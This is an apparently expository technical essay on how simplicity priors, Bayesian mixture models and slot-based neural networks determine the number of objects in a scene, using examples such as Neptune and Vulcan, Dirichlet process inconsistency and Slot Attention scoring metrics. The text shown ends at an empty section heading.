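The prior penalizes the length of a program, so positing more objects doesn't in itself lower a theory's weight. Suppose a program puts a ball on each of a table's 4,096 squares, and a camera sees only one corner. A short loop can place all the balls. Removing one that the camera can't see requires an exception. Naming an arbitrary square takes 12 bits, and the instruction to skip it takes more, so the exception lowers the program's weight by a factor of more than 4,096. Removing every unseen ball requires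 writing the edge of the camera's view into the program, which makes it longer than the program that includes them.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, applies this reasoning to the universe. By Hutter's rough estimate, a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and the shortest such program might take only a tenth of that. Stars, planets and people follow from the laws, so the program doesn't have to list them. But to predict what a particular person will see, the theory must also include that person's location. Hutter allows for about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars over the history of the universe. Picking out the Sun from a list of them takes 75 bits, picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the laws themselves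 require.

Hutter's rule is to minimise the length of the laws plus the length of the location. Without the location, the rule would absurdly favour a very short program that prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The program's output eventually contains every possible finite video, including the one of the red ball. But specifying where to find that video in the output takes about as many bits as the video itself, so the program is useless for prediction.

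A world model likewise needs extra bits to describe a ball if it has to specify the ball's position separately, but hardly any if its laws already imply the position. Most objects in a video need the extra bits, since no short law predicts where somebody left a box. Counting bits therefore often gives similar results to counting objects.

### Is program length the right thing to measure?

The online essay *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* argues that Solomonoff's prior measures the wrong thing. It argues that people who prefer simple theories care about what a theory says exists, specifically how many entities there are and how uniform the laws are. Program length presumably correlates with this kind of simplicity but isn't the same thing. The essay suggests assigning equal probability to broad theories about what exists, then dividing each theory's probability among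 its more specific versions. The more versions a theory has, the less probability each one gets.

As the essay acknowledges, it is hard to say what counts as one broad theory. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. Kelly (2005) illustrates the problem with colours in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*. If "blue" and "not blue" get equal shares of prior probability, then blue, red and yellow get unequal shares.

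Defenders of Solomonoff can reply that program length has an exact definition, while there is no agreed measure of an ontology's simplicity. The essay calls this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. That seems fair, since exactness doesn't make program length the right quantity. A reader's comment on the essay offers a better reply, which is to choose a programming language in which every program must state the initial conditions and the causal laws. Theories with simple ontologies then have short programs, and the two kinds of simplicity largely agree. The essay allows that this may be the best anyone can do. But the agreement then depends largely on the choice of language, which program length can't justify.

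### How much the language matters

The invariance theorem limits the effect of the language. Let $L_A(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that prints the data $x$. For any two universal languages, meaning languages that can express every computation, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|L_A(x) - L_B(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in $B$ gives a program in $A$ with the same output, so $L_A(x)$ exceeds $L_B(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter, however long $x$ is. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. For a large enough body of data, $c$ is a negligible part of the total length.

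With a finite amount of data, $c$ can still decide the outcome. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, the choice of language can change the hypotheses' relative lengths arbitrarily, because one can design a language that gives the shortest codes to the hypotheses one prefers. Calling such a language contrived doesn't settle the matter, because every universal language looks simplest when described in its own terms, where it needs an interpreter for every language except itself. Kelly finds the invariance theorem "scant comfort" for anyone who hopes that short programs point to the truth.

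In the earlier example with two clusters of brightness values, adding a second object at a distance of six saved 0.66 bits per measurement. These savings offset the bits needed for its parameters after about 6 measurements. If another language needs 100 more bits to state a two-object model, the savings offset the total only after about 170 measurements. Someone with 50 measurements would therefore find two objects in the first language and one in the second, without making a mistake in either.

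More data eventually settles that disagreement, because the two models predict different measurements. But data can't settle whether there are balls outside the camera's view, because the programs with and without them output exactly the same video. The programs' relative weights therefore never change, and a language with a single short instruction for "only what is in the camera's view" could permanently favour the program without them.

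The constant is only an upper limit. Switching between two ordinary programming languages will probably change the lengths of the one-ball and two-ball programs by similar amounts, so most of the change cancels when the programs are compared. This assumption is less safe for neural networks, because a network with built-in slots can, in effect, describe an object more briefly than a network without them.

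Kelly adds that the encoding of the data matters before any program runs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain time and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. A sensor that reports in these terms would label a ball that stays green "grue" before that time and "bleen" after it. A learner that favours constant sequences would therefore predict that the ball will turn blue, because its label would then stay "grue". The learner's prediction depends on the sensor's convention, even though that convention carries no information about the ball.

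### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice faced a choice between adding an object and changing a law. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and looked for an unseen body. Jansson and Tallant recount that he ruled out a comet and a planet inside Uranus's orbit, which would have visibly disturbed Saturn. He also ruled out a very distant planet, which would have needed so much mass that it would have disturbed Saturn too. This left one planet at a moderate distance beyond Uranus. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest pointed a telescope in Berlin at the position Le Verrier had predicted. They found Neptune within an hour, about a degree away, according to Whitmore (2026), in *Legacy and Refinements*.

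Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun slowly shifts, and the pull of the known planets didn't account for all of the shift. He put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The modern figure is 43. In September 1859 he proposed either another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan, or a group of smaller bodies. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* describes the calculation, which gave a planet halfway between Mercury and the Sun about as much mass as Mercury. Such a planet should have been bright, and Le Verrier asked why nobody had noticed it during a total eclipse or seen it cross the Sun's face. A swarm of small bodies would avoid this problem, so here he was willing to posit many objects instead of one.

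Astronomers searched for Vulcan through the 1870s and never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, a new theory of gravity, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet. Sheehan and Misch describe this as one of the first confirmations of the theory.

The proposals of Neptune, to explain errors in Uranus's predicted orbit, and Vulcan, to explain those in Mercury's, both kept Newton's short law and added about seven numbers, one for the planet's mass and six for its orbit. A penalty on program length could have favoured either proposal over a law modified to fit the errors. Uranus's errors changed over the years in a way that indicated where in the sky the unseen planet was, but Mercury's unexplained motion was a single rate that many combinations of mass and distance would produce.

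In 1859, simplicity alone would not have exposed Vulcan as a mistake, because a penalty can only rank theories that someone has thought of, and no one had yet thought of general relativity. Even in 1915, the shortest account of Mercury's orbit alone might still have included Vulcan, because Einstein's equations take longer to state than Newton's law. The stronger reasons to drop the planet were that searches had failed to find it and that Einstein's theory gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit without any adjustable number.

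A video model can posit an object that doesn't exist, as Le Verrier did when he proposed the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit. Suppose training has left the model with a fixed rule that balls roll straight unless something pulls them, and the model is then given a video of a red ball curving as it crosses a table. The shortest description that fits the rule may include a hidden object beside the ball's path, even if the real cause is a tilt in the table. More videos of the same table may only make the model's estimate of the object's position more precise, without removing the object.

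## Can Bayesian model selection count the objects?

Bayesian model selection can count objects reliably if the model describes every object exactly, which real models almost never do. It compares models by their marginal likelihoods. For a model $M$ with parameters $\theta$ and data $x$, the marginal likelihood is

$$p(x \mid M) = \int p(x \mid \theta, M)\,p(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta.$$

The first factor is the probability of the data under one setting of the parameters, and the second is the prior probability of that setting. A model's posterior probability, meaning its probability after the data arrive, is its marginal likelihood times its own prior probability, rescaled so that all the models' posteriors add up to 1. If a one-object model and a two-object model start out equally probable, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods is the posterior odds between them.

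### The automatic penalty

Suppose the lid and the body of the blue box both have brightness 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the camera has no noise. A one-object model gives the whole box a single brightness, with all ten values equally probable, so this observation has probability 1/10. A two-object model gives the lid and the body separate brightnesses, with all 100 combinations equally probable, so the observation has probability 1/100. Both models can fit the observation perfectly, but if they were equally probable beforehand, the one-object model is now ten times as probable as the two-object model. This is because the two-object model assigned 90% of its probability to combinations in which the lid and the body differ, which the observation rules out.

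Adding the second object lowers the marginal likelihood, without an explicit penalty, because it makes the model more flexible. The number of parameters does not matter in itself, so a parameter that affects no prediction leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged.

Real measurements are noisy. Take $n$ measurements with noise of variance 1 around an unknown mean, and let the prior for that mean be a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation $\tau$. The marginal likelihood is then

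$$p_0(x)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau^2 S^2}{2(1+n\tau^2)}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the measurements and $p_0(x)$ is the probability of the data if the mean were exactly 0. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, give the case $\tau = 1$. The exponential is large when some other mean fits the data much better than 0 does. The square root is the automatic penalty, and it grows with both the amount of data and the width of the prior.

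If we take 50 measurements from the lid and 50 from the body, the one-object model has one mean for all 100, and the two-object model has a mean for each part. The table gives the odds when both averages are 0, and when they are 0.3 and −0.3, a gap of three standard errors.

| Width of the prior, $\tau$ | Equal averages | Averages 0.6 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 for one object | 16 to 1 for two objects |
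| 10 | 50 to 1 for one object | 1.8 to 1 for two objects |
| 100 | 500 to 1 for one object | 5.6 to 1 for one object |

The last column uses the same data in every row, yet the favoured number of objects changes. The width of the prior hardly affects the estimated brightnesses, which are 0.588 apart at $\tau = 1$ and 0.600 apart at $\tau = 100$, but it has a large effect on the count. A researcher who chooses a very wide prior to seem neutral therefore favours fewer objects. With plenty of data, the penalty grows at the same rate as the code length per parameter in a two-part code, and the width of the prior adds a fixed amount.

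### Two ways to leave the number open

The simplest setting for counting objects is a mixture model. If the data come from $K$ sources, the probability of a measurement $x$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(x \mid \theta_k).$$

Each term is a component. The template $f$ describes what measurements from one object look like, $\theta_k$ holds the properties of object $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of measurements that come from it. Counting the objects means inferring $K$. The model leaves out nearly everything about a real scene, including where the pixels are and how they move, but a method that can't count objects in this model is unlikely to do better on video.

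One way to leave the number of components $K$ open is to give it a prior. A common choice gives $K = 1$ a probability of 0.1 and makes each larger value 10% less probable than the one before. Every finite number of components is then possible, and the data determine which values of $K$ remain probable.

The other way is a Dirichlet process mixture, which assumes infinitely many components, only some of which have produced any data so far. It assigns data points to clusters one at a time. After $n$ points, the next one joins a cluster that already has $a$ members with probability $a/(n+\alpha)$, and starts a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. A larger value of the concentration parameter $\alpha$ produces more clusters. At $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of clusters, before taking account of what the points look like, is 5.2 for 100 points and 9.8 for 10,000.

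A Dirichlet process mixture assumes infinitely many components, so people who use it to count things count the clusters in the data instead. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, describe an example from conservation biology in which researchers collected genetic samples from 216 impalas, partly to find out how many distinct populations there were. The developers of STRUCTURAMA, a program that uses a Dirichlet process, demonstrated it on these data, and biologists have since used it on apples, avocados, sardines and geckos. The count can matter to officials deciding which populations to protect.

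### What happens when the templates are right

Suppose the data come from a finite mixture and the model's template has exactly the right form. Nobile proved in 1994 that, with a prior on the number of components, the posterior probability of the true number then goes to 1 as the data grow. Miller (2022), in *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, gives a simpler and more general proof. It requires a prior that gives every number of components a positive probability, and a template, such as a bell curve, for which two different mixtures never produce the same distribution. The theorem allows for exceptions, but for the usual priors they make up a negligible share of the possible parameter values.

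The Dirichlet process fails to find the right number of clusters even with the right template. Miller and Harrison's simple example uses data from one standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's components are bell curves of variance 1 with unknown means, so a single component can match the distribution of the data exactly. Yet as the amount of data grows, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster goes to 0.

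Comparing a single cluster of all $n$ points with a split that leaves one point on its own shows why. At $\alpha = 1$, the prior makes each such split $n-1$ times less probable than the single cluster. But any of the $n$ points could be the one left out, so these splits together are about as probable as the single cluster. The data are only weak evidence against them, because splitting off a point lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of at most about 1.4. These splits alone keep the probability of one cluster from settling above 74%. Splitting off two points, then three, and so on adds to the odds against a single cluster in proportion to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, so these odds do too, though slowly.

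Miller and Harrison argue that the Dirichlet process posterior fails to settle on the true number of clusters mainly because the prior favors very unequal clusters, rather than because the expected number of clusters grows with the data. Given that 100 points form two clusters, the prior puts about 20% of its probability on sizes of 1 and 99, and only 0.4% on an even split. The penalty for adding a tiny cluster is therefore always fairly small. In a longer paper, they prove that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number for many other templates.

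They don't regard this as a defect of the Dirichlet process, which is very good at estimating the overall distribution of the data. A few extra components with tiny weights barely change that distribution, but each adds one to the count. Later work found that the process can recover the right number of components if $\alpha$ has a prior instead of a fixed value. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, note that it's unclear whether this result covers the mixtures people most often use for clustering, which are made of multidimensional bell curves of unknown shape.

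### What happens when the templates are slightly wrong

The guarantee that makes a prior on a finite number look like the better method holds only if the template is exactly right. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that made the data. *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) shows that even slight misspecification drives the posterior probability of every fixed number of components to 0 as the amount of data grows. With enough data, nearly all the posterior probability falls on there being more than a thousand objects, or more than any other number chosen in advance.

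The theorem applies when mixtures of the template can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution but never equal it. Similarly, a polygon with enough sides can come arbitrarily close to a circle, but any fixed number of sides limits how close it can get. Fitting more precise measurements of the circle therefore takes more sides.

The proof has two steps. First, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the true one. Second, mixtures with at most $k$ components can't come arbitrarily close to the true distribution. Suppose a sequence of them did. If their parameters converge, the limit is itself a mixture of at most $k$ components and equals the true distribution, which contradicts the assumption that the template is wrong. If the parameters run off to extremes, some component flattens out or narrows to a spike, and the sequence no longer approaches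 the true distribution. So some neighborhood of the true distribution contains no mixture of at most $k$ components, and the posterior eventually concentrates in that neighborhood.

A simplicity penalty doesn't prevent this, because it grows much more slowly than the evidence as data accumulate. For example, a Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Describing data from it with the best single bell curve takes about 0.10 bits per point more than using the right distribution. For 50 points, the excess is about 5 bits, less than the 8.5 bits needed for the three parameters of a second component. For 10,000 points, it is over 1,000 bits, while the three parameters need only 20. A smaller error only delays the problem. An extra component that saves just 0.001 bits per point shortens the description once there are about 22,000 points, fewer than the pixels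 in six 64-by-64 frames.

Setting a maximum number of components doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the posterior concentrates on the maximum. In their test, the prior gave equal probability to each count from one to six, and the data came from two components. The posterior concentrated on two when the data were Gaussian and on six when they were Laplace. A count that equals the maximum may therefore reflect only the researcher's choice of maximum.

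### How quickly the count goes wrong

Cai and colleagues ran the uncapped model on samples of 50, 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 points, each containing the smaller ones. The data came from either one source or two sources centred far apart, at −5 and 5. As the sample grew, the posterior concentrated on the right number of sources when they were bell curves, but the inferred number kept rising when they were Laplace distributions.

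They also tried data from two bell curves, centred at 5 and 10, with 1% of the points replaced by draws from a Laplace distribution centred at 0. The count diverged here too. Some of that increase is reasonable, since the stray points lie well away from both bell curves and could be called a third source. The Laplace data with one or two sources are cleaner evidence, because any increase in those cases is an error.

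Two sets of gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a sample, show the same pattern. One has 3,008 cells from mouse brains. With a random subset of 100 cells, the model inferred the same number of cell types that biologists had identified, but with more cells it inferred more types. The other has 203 samples of human lung tissue, and the smallest subsets again gave the right count. Cai and colleagues used a simple template that ignores correlations between genes, but their theorem implies that a more elaborate template would also eventually fail unless it were perfect. Biologists' labels are also an imperfect standard, since a cell type may have real subtypes.

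In the mouse data, the count was correct at 100 cells only because it happened to be passing through the right number as it rose with sample size. This can't be seen from the posterior at any one large sample size, because it concentrates on a few neighbouring numbers and so makes the count look certain. Repeating the analysis on subsets of different sizes can show whether the count keeps rising.

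### Merging the extra clusters

The simplest remedy is to correct the number of components after fitting the model. An algorithm called Merge-Truncate-Merge combines components that nearly coincide, then removes those with very little weight and merges them into the ones that remain. An earlier proof showed that this recovers the true number of components for some models, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to a wider range.

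Alamichel and colleagues tested merging on data from three bell curves, with samples of 20 to 20,000 points and a model that allowed up to ten components. With one common setting for the prior on the weights, the average count before merging rose from 4.9 at the smallest sample size to 8.7 at the largest. With a setting that strongly favours unequal weights, it stayed close to three at every sample size. For every sample size, some strength of merging brought the count back to three. However, no formula gives the right strength, and merging too strongly can remove every cluster. They suggest trying a range of strengths and looking for a plateau in the count.

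On 190 blood measurements, the plateau was at two. The "true" count of two came from an earlier mixture analysis, so this shows only that two methods agree. The proofs also assume that the template is right, so they cover the small extra clusters of the Dirichlet process but not the divergence that Cai and colleagues found.

### Tolerating a small misfit

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, address the wrong template directly. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks which parameters would have produced exactly these data. Their "coarsened" posterior asks which would have produced data close to these. For one natural measure of closeness, this is approximately the same as raising the probability of the data to the power

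$$\frac{1}{1+n/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less tolerance. The model then behaves as if it had $n/(1+n/\beta)$ data points, a number that never exceeds $\beta$. However much data arrive, the evidence for an extra component can't grow forever.

Their simplest example is a test of whether a coin is fair. Suppose 100,000 flips give 51% heads, and the extra percentage point comes from recording errors. The usual calculation gives odds of about 1.9 million to 1 against a fair coin. If the researcher allows for errors of about two percentage points, then $\beta = 1{,}250$ and the flips count as about 1,235. The probability that the coin is fair is then 96%. With 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, that probability falls below 1%.

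Miller and Dunson also applied the method to data from two lopsided bell curves, using a model with symmetric components. The ordinary posterior favoured more components as the sample grew, and at 10,000 points a typical result had many small ones, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses the method to sort cells into groups. Samples in this field are huge, and the groups rarely have the shapes that the model assumes.

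The drawback is that a real object can stay hidden forever if it changes the data by less than the tolerance. The modeler also has to choose $\beta$, which plays much the same role as the error setting that Mobahi and colleagues fitted to human segmentations.

*Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) applies the tolerance to each component separately. This suits the problem better because a missing object and a slightly wrong template can cause the same overall misfit, but a component that covers two objects will usually fit its own share of the data badly. The method scores how far each component is from the data it accounts for and adds a penalty that rules out unneeded components. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) extends the approach beyond mixtures and defines success as finding the true number of components whenever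 the error in each one is small enough.

Another option is to make the template more flexible, for instance by making each cluster a small mixture. *CliPS* (2026), which presents a method for identifying the clusters in a fitted mixture, reports that this makes the results considerably more robust to a wrong template. But it then has to be settled which small components belong to the same cluster, and this raises the original question of one object or several again at a lower level. Cai and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that nobody had worked out how the count behaves in such models as the data grow.

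### How much this matters in practice

Theorems about unlimited data may be a poor guide to datasets of ordinary size. Chaumeny and colleagues tested this on simulated data with four clusters, one of which held only 1% of the points. With 10,000 points and the right template, the Dirichlet process often found a few too many clusters. The extra clusters were small and varied from one posterior sample to the next, so good methods for summarising the samples as a single grouping removed them. Two such methods gave exactly four clusters in all 50 datasets. Other popular methods did much worse, and one returned 161 clusters in one example.

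Chaumeny and colleagues then switched to a template that can't represent correlated measurements, which made it wrong for one of the four clusters. The summaries didn't help here, and the best of them usually gave seven clusters instead of four. In the example the researchers show, four components covered the cluster the template couldn't describe, while the other three clusters stayed whole. They conjecture that a wrong template mostly splits true clusters without mixing them together, so that the results are still fairly easy to interpret.

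They found similar behaviour in the mouse brain data, this time using only the ten most variable genes. Biologists had identified seven cell types.

| Template | Most probable number, prior on a finite number | Most probable number, Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|
| Allows correlated genes | 8 | 8 |
| Ignores correlations | 16 | 18 |

The choice of template mattered far more than the choice between the two priors, so in practice the theorem about wrong templates is more worrying than the one about the Dirichlet process.

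A model can get the number of clusters almost right and still draw many of the boundaries in the wrong places. The better template found eight clusters, close to the number of cell types, but its agreement with the biologists' labels was about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The template that found twice as many clusters scored about 0.34.

### More pixels, more objects

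A world model's object templates are never exactly right. A template might give an object a single colour plus random noise, but real objects have highlights, shadows, worn edges and blur. The theorem of Cai and colleagues then suggests that more data about the same scene can lead the model to posit more spurious objects.

The formula for the lid and the body of the box also shows how this could happen to the red ball. Suppose the lit half of the ball is brighter than the shaded half by a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, and the prior has width 10. With 1,000 pixels in each half, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of one object. With a sharper camera that gives 10,000 pixels in each half, they are about 100 million to 1 in favour of two. There is still only one ball, but the model now has enough data to detect that its brightness is not uniform, and this model can correct that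 error only by adding an object. A template that included shading would treat the ball as one object until some smaller error, such as a scratch missing from the template, became detectable.

Video adds another source of error. Many models treat the noise in each measurement as independent, but a passing shadow or a flickering lamp affects many pixels and frames together. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) shows that models that group whole curves, such as measurements of a quantity over time, tend to find too many clusters when they wrongly assume independent errors. A model of the ball could similarly treat a patch of flickering light as a separate object.

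The theorem's implications for world models are limited in three ways. It concerns independent measurements from one fixed source, so it applies most directly to more pixels or more frames of the same scene. It applies less directly to a thousand videos of different balls, because a model that can revise its template may use them to learn how balls are usually shaded. The theorem also assumes exact Bayesian inference, while large neural networks learn by approximate methods that may stop well before adding the extra objects. Finally, it predicts that the count will eventually grow, but not how much data it takes for the first spurious object to appear.

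Within those limits, models that can add components freely clearly err toward too many objects. A stronger simplicity penalty delays the extra objects, but a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data can't prevent them indefinitely. Such a model also needs a better template, a tolerance for small misfits or a way to merge the extra components. AXIOM, a game-playing system built from mixture models, merges components as it learns.

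## What decides how many objects a slot-based network finds?

In most slot-based networks, the number of objects found depends mainly on the number of slots, which a researcher chooses before training. With too many slots, the network usually splits objects, and with too few, it has to merge them. The number found also depends on the training task and on whether the things in the training videos ever move separately. Since 2016, researchers have tried penalties and rules that let the number vary from image to image.

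### How Slot Attention divides an image

Most current slot networks use Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Simplified Priors for Object-Centric Learning* (Patil, Radler and colleagues, 2024) sets out the algorithm line by line. An encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors, one for each small patch. The $K$ slots are also vectors, and they start as random draws from the same bell curve, whose mean and spread the network learns, so no slot has a fixed role such as "the ball" or "the left side".

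The network then repeats a short procedure, typically three times. It computes a match score $m_{ij}$ between slot $i$ and patch $j$, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions after a learned transformation. It then converts the scores for each patch into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{m_{lj}}}.$$

This formula is a softmax over the slots, so each patch's shares add up to 1, and one slot can gain a larger share only if the others lose some of theirs. If a patch of the red ball has scores of 4, 1 and 1 with three slots, the first slot gets 91% of the patch and the others get 4.5% each. Unlike Slot Attention, ordinary attention takes the softmax over the patches, which would let all three slots attend fully to the ball.

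Next, each slot takes the average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j a_{ij}},$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed version of patch $j$. A small recurrent network combines $u_i$ with the slot's previous value, and the next round begins. A slot that started slightly closer to the ball's patches becomes more like them, so it gets a larger share of them the next time.

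Finally, a decoder blends the slots' masked drawings into one image, as in Loci-Looped. Training minimises the squared difference between this image and the original. Newer systems reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels, which works better on photographs. Training uses no labels showing which pixels make up an object.

The procedure closely resembles soft k-means, a clustering method that moves $K$ centres towards the points nearest to them. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, removed every learned part from the grouping step, leaving only the shares and the weighted average. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, this version matched outlines of objects drawn by people almost as well as the full one, scoring 37.4 against 38.3. Most of the grouping therefore seems to come from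 slots competing for patches, at least when a pretrained network supplies the features.

### A limit with no charge below it

Each patch's shares across the $K$ slots add up to 1, so every patch must be assigned to at least one slot, and there can be at most $K$ groups. This limit is a very crude simplicity penalty, because it treats all object counts up to $K$ alike and rules out anything higher.

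Training encourages the network to use every available slot. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026) point out in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* that reconstruction usually improves with more slots, and that no part of the objective encourages one object per slot. If two slots can describe a car slightly better than one, splitting the car between them lowers the training error. In the capped mixture models that Cai and colleagues tested, the number of components also rose to whatever maximum the researcher had set.

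The weighted average probably adds to the problem. Suppose a slot wins no patches and has only a 5% share of each. Dividing by the sum of its shares cancels the 5%, so the slot receives the average of the whole image, at the same strength as any other slot. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) describes this failure in video. When an object disappears behind another, its slot has only small shares of the visible patches, but the division scales them up and the slot starts to absorb other objects. If a red ball rolls behind a blue box, the ball's slot may start to represent the box.

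Removing the division causes the opposite failure. When Joy and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a plain weighted sum, slots with low attention weights shrank towards zero, and the model collapsed to a few active slots. The division therefore keeps every slot active, which makes it hard for a spare slot to stay empty.

### Scoring the division

Scores that compare a model's masks with a dataset's labels differ in which mistakes they penalize. The most common one, the adjusted Rand index, measures how often the model and the labels agree on whether a pair of pixels belongs together. The adjustment corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

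One number can't distinguish splitting from merging. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the index into two parts. Precision measures what share of the pairs that the model groups together belong to one object, so merging lowers it. Recall measures what share of the pairs that belong to one object are grouped together by the model, so splitting lowers it. Both have the same adjustment for chance, and the Rand index always lies between them.

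Mean best overlap matches each labelled object with the predicted mask that fits it best, then divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The score is the average of these ratios over the objects, usually given as a percentage.

Suppose a scene contains a box of 1,000 pixels and two balls of 100 pixels each. One model cuts the box into equal halves, and another puts both balls in one slot.

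| Mistake | Adjusted precision | Adjusted recall | Adjusted Rand index | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box split in half | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 83% |
| Two balls merged | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 67% |

The Rand index gives the merging model a much better score, while best overlap gives the splitting model a better one. The Rand index counts pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of an object's size. Cutting the box separates 250,000 pairs that belong together, while merging the balls joins only 10,000 that don't.

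Researchers usually leave background pixels out of the Rand index. This favours merging even more, because a mask can then extend over the whole background without lowering the score. In a photograph of a single object, a model that puts everything in one slot gets a perfect score, by the usual convention, while a model that splits the object even once gets 0. A model that never separates anything would therefore have an average score equal to the proportion of photographs with only one object.

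Something close to this happened in Joy and colleagues' experiments. Their collapsed model had the highest foreground Rand index on VOC, 0.499, compared with 0.186 for ordinary Slot Attention, but its best overlap was 19.2%, about half that of Slot Attention. For this reason, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) left the foreground index out of their main results in *When Slots Compete*. They noted that merging slots had nearly doubled it on one dataset, from 32.24 to 64.11.

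Best overlap has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize leftover fragments once each object has a good match. In *Adaptive Slot Attention*, Fan, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested fixed numbers of slots on MOVi-E, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with up to 23 objects. Increasing the number of slots from 9 to 24 raised best overlap from 25.4% to 30.5% but lowered the Rand index from 76.0 to 62.0 out of 100, so the better number of slots depended on the score used.

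### Too many slots and too few

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how the number of slots, $K$, affects slot networks. They used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with up to ten simple shapes, so 11 slots are enough for the objects and the background. The number of slots can differ between training and testing, so they tried 225 combinations of the two numbers, with three random starts each.

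Training with many more than 11 slots gave high precision and poor recall, which means the models split objects. Some of the pieces made sense to people, such as the separate sides of a cube. Training with far too few slots lowered both scores. The models had to merge objects, but they also split some and put pieces of different objects into the same slot, so a shortage of slots doesn't simply produce a coarser version of the correct division.

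The number of slots used at test time mattered much less than the number used in training. Adding slots at test time did little harm to a model trained with about 11, though removing them caused it to merge objects. No number of slots at test time could repair a model trained with the wrong number. This suggests that the number of slots in training shapes what the network learns to treat as an object, not only how many objects it has room for. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest training on a curated dataset whose maximum number of objects is known, then allowing plenty of slots for new scenes.

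The same pattern appeared in two other slot networks, one for video and one for 3D scenes, on four more datasets. All of the data were synthetic. Fan and colleagues later found similar behaviour on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Increasing the number of slots from 6 to 33 raised precision from 82% to 91% but lowered recall from 70% to 27%.

Reconstruction error can be measured without labels, but it is an unreliable guide to the right number of slots. Across the CLEVR models, reconstruction quality had a correlation of 0.88 with precision and only 0.45 with the Rand index. A good reconstruction is evidence that the model hasn't merged objects, but only weak evidence that it hasn't split them, as one would expect from an objective that rewards fit and doesn't penalize extra slots.

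Giving the video model a box around each object in the first frame improved recall. When there were too many slots, having it also predict the boxes in the last frame improved recall further. These models do better partly because a person or a simulator has already identified the objects.

### Predicting a new viewpoint

Changing the training task reduced splitting without any labels. Zimmermann and colleagues used 3D scenes, each with three camera views, for which five slots were enough. When models reconstructed the views they were given, recall again fell as soon as there were more than five slots. When models instead had to predict the scene from a different camera position, recall declined much more slowly, and the drop only became noticeable at the extreme of 48 slots. Switching between two architectures, or between one input view and two, made little difference, so the effect seems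 to come from the task.

Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesize that splitting has no advantage here because a part never appears from a different angle than the object it belongs to. This explanation seems incomplete, since the parts of a rigid object don't move separately in single images either. Perhaps reconstructing a visible patch requires only its appearance, while drawing it from a new angle also requires the object's shape and orientation. Two slots that share a cube would then both have to store that information, so the new task would penalize splitting more even though the objective contains no explicit penalty for using slots.

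The models also mostly divided scenes at the level of detail used in the labels, even though 48 slots left plenty of room to represent the sides of a cube as separate objects. This surprised the researchers.

### An arm and a ball in one slot

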